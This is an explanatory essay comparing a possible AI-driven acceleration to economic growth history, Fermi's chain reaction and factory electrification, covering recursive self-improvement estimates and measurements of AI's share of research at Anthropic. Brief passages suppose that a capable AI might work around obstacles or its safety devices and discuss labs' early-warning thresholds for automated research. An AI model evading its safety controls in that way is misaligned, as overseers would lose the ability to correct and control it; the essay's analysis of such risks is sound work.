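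Kremer had one piece of evidence that does not depend on ancient growth rates. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BCE. The regions with larger expected initial populations had more advanced technology in 1500, with no exceptions. The probability of such an exact match by chance is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, so population need not be the cause.

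More recently, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity, the output modern economies get from a given amount of labor and capital, rises by roughly equal amounts, such as from 100 to 102 to 104, rather than by equal percentages, so its growth rate slowly falls. This is evidence against extending even today's exponential trend, let alone a hyperbolic one. It is weaker evidence against Davidson's scenario, because none of the economies studied had machines that could replace their researchers.

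Garfinkel's criticism therefore most weakens forecasts that give a specific year, such as 2047. The argument that AI could restore the loop depends mainly on whether AI can do nearly all the work, which ancient population figures cannot show.

### Bottlenecks

Even very capable AI might be unable to do some necessary work. Suppose that a tenth of all labor goes into tasks that only people can do, and that all other work is useless unless those tasks are done. If AI takes over the other nine-tenths, every worker can move to the remaining tasks, and output can rise at most tenfold. Further growth would then depend on how much people can get done in those tasks.

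A tenfold rise spread over 30 years means growth of about 8% a year. Over eight years it means 33% a year, which is explosive by Davidson's definition. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* similarly concludes that partial automation could cause a short surge if it happened within about ten years. A bottleneck of this kind therefore limits how far explosive growth can go, but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

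In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), the fuller review behind that summary, Erdil and Besiroglu find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labor, but think high confidence in it would be a mistake. They leave several questions open, including how strictly governments will regulate AI, how much physical production will hold back growth, and how quickly automation can proceed. Customers may also prefer a human nurse or teacher, and firms may need years to reorganize around AI, as they did with electricity.

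Davidson also lists mining, transport and the time people need to adjust to new inventions as possible obstacles. He thinks that probably none of these would keep growth below 30%, because the rewards for removing an obstacle would be so large and only one country would need to remove it. He says he spent very little time on the question, though. Large economies have grown by 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. World growth of 30% would be three times the best sustained national rate.

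### Looking for early signs

If growth were about to explode, economic data might already show signs of it. Davidson reports that the economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in a 2021 paper and did not find them.

Total output can mislead anyone who repeats the search, because building data centers adds to it whether or not the AI they run is useful. Output per hour worked is a better guide, because it should rise unusually fast if AI is replacing workers across the economy.

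Under Davidson's mechanism, the owners of machines should also receive a larger share of income as it becomes easier to replace workers with machines. Workers' share of US income has fallen since about 2000, but the decline began long before AI could replace many of them. Their share can also fall for other reasons, such as high profits at companies with few competitors.

Even if none of these signs is present today, their absence is weak evidence about the 2030s. A sector that makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year adds only about one percentage point to growth, which ordinary fluctuations can easily hide. Three or four years later it would account for most of total growth. Hanson worked through a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041. In that year the growth rate rises by 6% of its previous value, for instance from 4% to 4.24%, after rising by less than 0.4% the year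 before. Six years later the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. National accounts would give almost no warning of such a transition. Davidson expects a slower build-up, of which they would give good warning. He wrote in 2021 that the lack of early signs was a reason to doubt explosive growth within about two decades.

### Who could steer it

Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, and Roodman writes that people hardly foresaw it or the agricultural revolution. Governments tried to control parts of it. Britain banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but the technology spread to Europe and America anyway. Attempts to limit the harm were more successful, though they came late. In 1833, Parliament passed the first factory law with paid inspectors, 62 years after Richard Arkwright began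 building his cotton mill at Cromford.

A delay of that length was tolerable because the technology also changed over decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what would happen if technology advanced ten times faster but people did not speed up. It would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine the Cuban missile crisis at ten times the speed, lasting 31 hours and giving President Kennedy 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". AI advisers might help, but parliaments, courts and elections would still run on their existing schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some rules, such as agreements on sharing power, have to be in place before the acceleration begins.

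The loop that AI might restore is in one respect easier to control than the old one, because far fewer decision-makers determine how fast it grows. Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the world's population steady by keeping families to just over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, since it would have to influence every couple on Earth. Fertility fell without any such worldwide mechanism, mostly through the separate choices of hundreds of millions of families. An AI population grows when companies and governments buy chips and build large data centers, which are hard to hide. Only a few of them make these decisions, and they could slow the loop deliberately, whereas no farming society could have stopped the spread of agriculture. However, a single country that declined to slow down might be enough to keep the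 loop running, which is the same difficulty Davidson raises about bottlenecks.

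## The nuclear chain reaction: a threshold and a feedback loop

If AI began to improve AI, the feedback loop could run away or fade out, and the history of economic growth does not settle which. Nuclear physicists can answer the same question about a pile of uranium with a single number, and people often use that number when they argue about an intelligence explosion.

### The first reactor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three new neutrons. Some escape or are absorbed by other materials, and some split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If k is 0.5, 1,000 fissions lead to 500 and then to 250, and the reaction dies out. If k is 2, the same 1,000 lead to 2,000 and then to 4,000. If k is exactly 1, the number of fissions stays the same.

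Below the threshold, a pile still multiplies stray neutrons. Each one starts a chain of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. With a steady supply of stray neutrons, the radiation settles at a constant level, which is steeply higher for values of k closer to 1. When k is above 1, the sum has no limit and the radiation keeps growing.

In 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues built the first reactor from layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. Yudkowsky (2008) recounts the December 2 test in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Layer 57 was in place, and only rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction down. Fermi ordered the last rod out a little at a time, and after each step the radiation rose and then leveled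 off. At 3:25 p.m. he asked for another twelve inches and announced that this time it would not level off. With k at 1.0006, the radiation doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down.

Yudkowsky argued that a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 look almost the same but lead to very different results. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 could have caused a disaster.

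### Why Fermi had time to react

A gain of 0.06% per generation of neutrons is tiny, so the speed of the reaction depends on how quickly the generations follow one another. When k is only slightly above 1, the doubling time is roughly

0.69 × g/(k − 1)

where g is the average time from one fission to the next. In a graphite pile, most neutrons take about a thousandth of a second to cause another fission. If all of them did, Fermi's pile would have doubled every 0.69 × 0.001/0.0006 = 1.15 seconds, and the growth that took 28 minutes would have taken 16 seconds. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second for this case, which would suit a reactor with shorter-lived neutrons.

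But about 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when fragments of the split atoms decay, on average some 13 seconds after the fission. They are rare, yet so late that they dominate the average:

g = 0.994 × 0.001 + 0.006 × 13 ≈ 0.079 seconds

The doubling time is then about 91 seconds, close to what Fermi observed. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred slowed the reaction about eightyfold and gave people time to push a rod back in.

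This protection ends when the full k rises above about 1.006, because the prompt neutrons, those that come out at once, can then sustain the reaction by themselves. Counting only prompt neutrons, Fermi's pile had a k of 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the late ones arrived. At a full k of 1.01, the reaction would double in less than a fifth of a second. A reactor therefore has two thresholds less than 1% apart. The reaction starts to grow at the lower one and becomes too fast for anyone to control by hand at the upper one. In a nuclear explosion, according to Yudkowsky, k might be about 2.3.

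### Turing, Good and Yudkowsky

Alan Turing applied the chain reaction analogy to minds in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), while answering the objection that a machine can only do what people tell it to. He compared an idea entering a mind to a neutron entering an atomic pile. In most minds, he thought, an idea produces less than one idea in reply, but in a few it grows into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be super-critical?" Turing was writing about ideas within a single mind, not about machines that design better machines. He admitted that the passage was not a convincing argument and described it as a recitation "tending to produce belief".

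I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computers, added the feedback loop in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's argument shows that a loop would exist but does not determine its k. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, that successor designs one that is 5 points better still, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its predecessor, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points.

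Yudkowsky considered the size of k an open question and in 2013 described three possibilities. In a "fizzle", k is below 1 because improvements become exponentially harder to find, and AI researchers soon achieve little more than human ones. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, and economic growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 even for improvements an AI can make immediately, by rewriting its software or taking over more computers, without needing a new chip factory.

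He added that he was not arguing by analogy. He pointed out that controlling AI differs from controlling a reactor because a capable AI might work around an obstacle if its goals gave it a reason to, whereas uranium does not push a cadmium rod back out.

### What plays the part of k

For AI, the counterpart of k is the return on research effort when AI systems do the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define this return in terms of algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. They ask whether, with no additional staff or chips, a 1% gain in efficiency speeds up the discovery of further gains by more than 1%. If so, progress accelerates by itself.

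Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If each 1% gain speeds up discovery by 1.2%, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and in theory infinitely many doublings would take less than eight years in total. If each 1% gain speeds up discovery by 0.8%, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes three and a half years.

Below this threshold, AI research only slows down, whereas a chain reaction dies out. Above it, each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas the doubling time in a reactor with a fixed k stays constant.

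Cunningham and colleagues turn the condition into a product of three terms:

return to research × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. They put the third term at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher than Opus 4.7.

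Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive after Claude had gained 16 points, and sixteen successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. The product of the three terms is then about 0.56, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, but also that the gain per point is rising.

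The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is uncertain. The table below lists four published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The other columns follow from their formula, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
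| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to reach the threshold. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain per point would be about 4%, too little on any of these estimates. The loop is probably still below the threshold, but the data are too poor to be confident.

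### Fuel, difficulty and delay

A nuclear pile has two separate quantities, fuel and neutrons. The amount and arrangement of the uranium determine the multiplication factor k, and the neutrons multiply without adding any uranium. The simplest models of self-improving AI have only one quantity, intelligence, which grows and also determines how fast it grows. Fire may be a closer comparison, because a fire's own heat keeps it burning.

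More detailed models partly meet this objection by treating computing power, staff and data separately from the AI's abilities. Computing power can then correspond to the fuel, since adding chips removes a bottleneck and strengthens the loop. But better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips, whereas neutrons do not supply more uranium.

Another objection is that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, whereas k stays constant in a pile that nobody disturbs. Some algorithms can also be improved only so far. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves some parts of the process until the parts it cannot improve limit overall progress.

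Such limits are a reason to doubt endless acceleration, but they still allow a large burst. In a bomb, k falls below 1 about a millionth of a second after the reaction starts, because the core blows itself apart. By then the bomb has released enough energy to destroy a city. We can't infer from the threshold alone how far AI would get before its own k fell below 1.

The need for experiments and hardware may slow AI's feedback loop, as delayed neutrons slow a reactor's. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The world's stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months. If the loop needs new chips to exceed the threshold, it can go no faster than companies can make and install them. If better software is enough, the loop resembles a reactor running on prompt neutrons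 alone. According to The Decoder's summary of a June 2026 Anthropic report, one of its three scenarios is full self-improvement with computing power as the only limit on the pace.

That limit could cap progress as well as delay it. Some evidence suggests that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. So if developers stopped adding computing power, better algorithms might soon stop producing better models.

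### Needing fewer experiments

Physics fixes the share of delayed neutrons, but the number of experiments needed to make a discovery depends partly on who chooses them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI chooses experiments, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with 40 hours of computing time on a single chip.

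Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Anthropic found a similar trend in real research sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At difficult moments, Claude picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

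Jaffe and Sherburn added this efficiency to the model by Cunningham and colleagues because doubling it has the same effect as doubling the computing power available for experiments. In a laboratory where AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the loop would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions about how much a smarter AI researcher is worth compared with more copies of the same one. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations.

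There are good reasons for caution. The problems had quick, clear scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems this could be chance. Ignoring computing time, the quality of the models' final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, without accelerating. None of the 540 AI solutions they examined contained a truly new component, but neither did any of the human experts' solutions. The test also left out choosing which problems to work on.

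### How much AI research AI now does

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

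IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation, so Anthropic relied on its own AI to assess its AI's contribution.

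The share of the work that AI does is not itself a value of k. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. But the 26% excludes any time Claude saves on tasks that people still lead.

METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit where Cunningham works, tried to measure the speed-up directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

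In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

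AI progress could double in speed even if its feedback loop is below the threshold. In Fermi's reactor, radiation rose each time someone pulled the control rod out further, but it leveled off every time until the last. AI companies constantly add chips, staff and money, which is like pulling the rod out further. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but nobody has held all the inputs constant to see whether progress would keep speeding up.

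### Recognizing the threshold beforehand

Fermi could name the critical layer in advance because his team measured the neutrons as the pile grew. The radiation below the threshold is proportional to 1/(1 − k), so its inverse shrinks toward zero as k approaches 1. The team could plot that inverse against the number of layers and extend the line to see where it would reach zero. Commenters on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay objected that Fermi had a precise, tested model of neutrons, while Yudkowsky had no such model of AI.

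The nearest equivalent today would be to estimate the three-term product regularly and extrapolate to the date when it reaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this arguably the most important measurement for judging whether a self-sustaining acceleration will occur. The estimate would require data that only the companies have. For example, there are almost no public figures on how much they spend on running AI for their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI speeds up its own development. An easier substitute would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

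Even good data might not reveal that k had risen slightly above 1. Fermi's pile averaged about 760 neutron generations a minute, so an excess of 0.06% soon became obvious. New AI models, by contrast, appear every few months. If a 1% gain in efficiency sped up discovery by 1.01%, each doubling would take only 0.7% less time than the last, a change nobody could distinguish from noise for years. A large jump in k would be easier to see but would leave less time to respond.

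Companies have therefore set themselves warning thresholds based on the pace of research, which they could cross while k is still below 1. These thresholds have also been hard to apply. In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research less than twofold. In a private version, it called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

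The acceleration also surprised people who study it closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Fermi's team guarded against its own mistakes by setting an emergency rod to drop automatically at a chosen level of radiation. At 11:30 that morning the rod dropped, though the pile had not yet reached the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Fermi sent everyone to lunch, and they resumed at two o'clock.

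## Electricity: a powerful technology that spreads slowly

People who compare AI to electricity are thinking about the people and businesses that use it, while those who compare it to a chain reaction are mostly thinking about the companies that build it. An invention changes the economy only after factories, offices and households find a use for it. Electricity did change the economy, but American factories had used electric motors for more than 35 years before their productivity jumped.

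The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Three years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes his point that this observer came about as long after Edison's light bulb (1879) and first power stations (1881) as David's readers did after an early memory chip (1969) and the microprocessor (1970). By the turn of the century, only 3% of homes had electric light.

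### Motors without new factories

A factory in 1880 usually had one large steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. Devine reports in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) that the whole network turned all day, no matter how few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

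Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, the year after Edison began selling power. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts that carried power to the machines. In 1895 a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The motor was cleaner than a steam engine and ran at a steadier speed, but the layout of the factory floor did not change.

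Some manufacturers then tried group drive, in which several smaller motors each turn a short shaft for one group of machines. In 1893, Westinghouse and Siemens-Halske offered the owners of a mill in Columbia, South Carolina, large motors to turn ordinary line shafts. General Electric's salesman won the contract with the most expensive bid, which proposed seventeen 65-horsepower motors, mounted on the ceiling, for separate groups of machines.

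The shafts disappeared only with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Machines could then stand wherever the work required. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the resulting savings. Factories could have a single story and lighter walls, because the building no longer had to support heavy shafting. Materials moved in a line from one machine to the next instead of back and forth, and a manager could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

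The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing. The last two columns show the change over the preceding ten years.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | +27% | −23% |
| 1899 | 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

Between 1899 and 1919 the electric share rose about tenfold, yet productivity growth slowed slightly. Owners were often adding motors to equipment they already had, so they paid for more capital without getting much more output. In the 1920s the electric share rose by only another 25 percentage points, but firms were now building factories designed for unit drive, and output per hour grew by 72%. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

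### Why it took so long

Engineers understood the advantages early. In 1891 H. C. Spaulding was already urging his fellow engineers to distribute power within factories by wire. But the old factories still worked, and it seldom paid to scrap them. A generation of architects and engineers also had to work out the details for each industry, learning on the job. Electricity from regional power companies became much cheaper only after 1914, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build. A few older plants kept their line shafts until the 1960s.

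Electricity was not the only cause of the surge. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year moved to the United States, but the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than ten years before. Employers therefore had a strong reason to reorganize, whether or not they used electric motors. David's 1990 article statistically linked about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity to growth in electric motor capacity.

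The delay could easily have been longer or shorter. David stresses in *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, that such transitions depend on circumstances and on the path already taken. Based on his comparison, he had suggested that American productivity growth might pick up, and in the mid-1990s it did. But that boom lasted only about a decade, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that continued into the 1970s.

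The history of electricity is a good reason to expect some delay with AI, but it is very little help in predicting the date, because the result depends on the starting point. Edison first sold power in 1882, and the surge began 37 years later, in 1919. Counting 37 years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gives 2059. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began winning image-recognition contests, gives 2049, and counting from 1956, when AI got its name, gives 1993.

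### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they expect it to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean minor. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea.

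Their argument separates four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The AI examples and most of the limits in the table come from Narayanan's 2025 slides, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Generators, alternating current | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Products | Motors, lamps | A code editor with AI built in | Models can do things that they cannot do reliably |
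| Early adoption | A motor turning the old line shaft | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and some uses are unsafe |
| Adaptation | Factories designed for unit drive | Extreme personalization | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adaptation takes the longest. Even the step from invention to product can be slow. An AI model can pass the bar exam, for example, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them "within five years". Narayanan reports in his slides that the profession is projected to grow for decades.

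The slides also include a feedback loop that slows invention. AI companies have already trained their models on most of the internet, so further progress has to come from using AI in the world and learning from the results. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. If Narayanan is right, slow adoption delays the development of more capable AI as well as AI's effects.

### What follows for prediction and control

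If every stage has a speed limit, a sudden improvement in models will not by itself cause sudden economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformative effects to take decades and reject the idea of a fast takeoff.

They also think people can watch the change, because each stage has its own measure. Benchmarks track methods, while products can be tested in experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Surveys show who has adopted AI, and economic statistics show whether firms have adapted. An observer in 1910 with similar measures would have had warning of electricity's effect on productivity but could not have predicted when it would come, since the electric share climbed for thirty years before productivity responded.

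Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their own forecast. They write that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial society would be like, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

They expect people and organizations to stay in control, and directing and checking AI to make up more and more of each job. They want governments to make society resilient, for instance by protecting the free press and fair labor markets. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence because they think these would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. According to the slides, such measures also tend to concentrate power, and restricting AI to a few actors makes any eventual shock more sudden.

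The history of electricity partly supports them. Early wiring caused many fires, and American insurers and engineers agreed on a national electrical code in 1897, fifteen years after Edison's first sales of power. Regulating the power companies took longer. Holding companies came to control whole regional networks, and Congress did not give regulators the power to break them up until 1935, after some had collapsed. Society could tolerate these delays because the damage from faulty wiring was limited to one building at a time.

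*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, because AI's harms could be global and irreversible. It also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution in how it reorganizes work, and to the past fifty years of computing, from the personal computer to the smartphone, in its continuity with earlier technology. Makrehchi concludes that AI is partly a break with the past and partly a continuation of it, and recommends combining support for innovation with safety rules. But the analogies can imply conflicting policies. Electricity's regulators corrected mistakes after they happened, which would not work for an irreversible harm.

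### How quickly people and firms are adopting AI

By a simple count of users, AI has spread much faster than electricity did. Edison's light bulb took twenty years to reach 3% of American homes. Less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, surveys found about 40% of American adults using generative AI. Much of the difference is due to infrastructure, since a house needed new wiring for electric light but not for AI.

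Most of these users did not use AI much. Narayanan's slides put its share of work hours at 0.5% to 3.5%, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week, and the resulting gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain is a quarter of the share of hours, which implies that AI makes the time people spend using it 25% more productive. On that assumption, every adult in the country could adopt AI with little effect on the economy unless they also used it for far more of their work.

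The share of work hours is also a fairer comparison with the electric share of factory power. By this measure, AI in 2025 had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories at some point between 1889 and 1899. Motors took between 6 and 16 years to get that far, while generative AI took less than three. Hours and horsepower aren't directly comparable, but AI seems to be spreading several times faster than motors did, even accounting for how heavily each is used.

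Reports from 2026 show AI adoption moving at very different speeds in different places. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians published in November by the newsletter How to Think About Technology, says people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Adoption is much faster at AI companies. Electric motors' share of factory power rose from under 1% in 1889 to 25% in 1909. The share of AI research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose by about as much in six months.

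Anthropic is an unusual firm because its staff build the technology and know it better than almost anyone. Its experience still matters to the argument, because a company that uses its own AI for research does not have to wait for customers, new laws or new buildings, and so avoids most of the delays in the later stages.

### What electricity could not do

Electricity supplied power, but people had to work out how to use it. Factories had to wait for the few architects and engineers who knew how to design for unit drive. AI that could do their work would remove this shortage. It could plan the reorganization of thousands of firms at once, or help start new ones that had no old plant to write off. This is the most important disanalogy for timing, because the shortage was one of the main causes of the delay.

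Generative AI can also help with research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, argue that it is both a general-purpose technology and one of the "inventions of methods of invention", like the compound microscope. They still think its contribution to growth will depend on how fast the economy can absorb it, and economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

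The analogy is also weak on control. Before installing a motor, an engineer in 1900 could calculate how much current it would draw and choose a fuse to match. Nobody can calculate in this way what a large AI model will do in a new situation. A capable AI might also look for ways around its safety devices, which neither a motor nor uranium does. Ordinary institutions may be too slow to regulate something that can respond to their rules.

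Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if AI's impacts arrive gradually, AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that the impacts may well be gradual at first without AI being normal. It allows that Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about policy, though for other reasons.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. Theahura has not yet heard a reason why it couldn't, and suggests that companies can teach AI a task by paying people to record themselves doing it and then training the next model on the recordings.

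Narayanan would answer that more intelligence helps with some tasks more than others. People lose to computers at chess because they cannot calculate as much. Medical research is limited by what anyone knows, and learning more takes trials on patients. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. A clever plan is also not enough to change a law or get a hospital to accept the liability. David's 1990 article gave another reason for delay, which applies more to computers than to motors. Buildings wear out, so every firm eventually has a chance to redesign them, but a firm's records and procedures can last indefinitely.

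How long firms have to adapt to AI depends largely on whether advanced systems can be developed in a laboratory or must learn on the job. If they must learn on the job, firms will have years to adapt to weaker systems in the meantime. *Lab vs. Life: What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?* examines the assumptions behind this slow timeline. If laboratory training is enough, a very capable system could arrive before most firms have reorganized around its predecessors. AI's recent successes in mathematics are evidence that laboratories can get very far where a computer can check the answer, but they are much weaker evidence that laboratories can teach AI to run a hospital or a factory.

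### The later replies

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also said that readers who adopted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. The thesis is mostly about what happens after a technology is invented, so how capable a new model is neither confirms nor refutes it.

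In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a commenter paraphrases an interview in which Narayanan said his assessment would change significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

Narayanan still held to the framework in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through self-improving AI. He acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that researchers like himself were among the first who had to adapt. But he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also warned that people who expect AI to replace them may stop building skills, and so miss what could be the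 best time in history to build them.

His exception covers much of what the two sides disagree about. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept nearly everything Narayanan says about the years before it, but would still disagree with him about how likely the explosion is and whether the resulting AI would have to wait for firms and laws to change. Electric motors did not design better motors, so factory electrification offers little guidance on either point.

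## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

Narayanan's forecast of slow change holds unless AI leaps ahead of its past trend, so it matters how often technologies do that. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

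### Turning a jump into years

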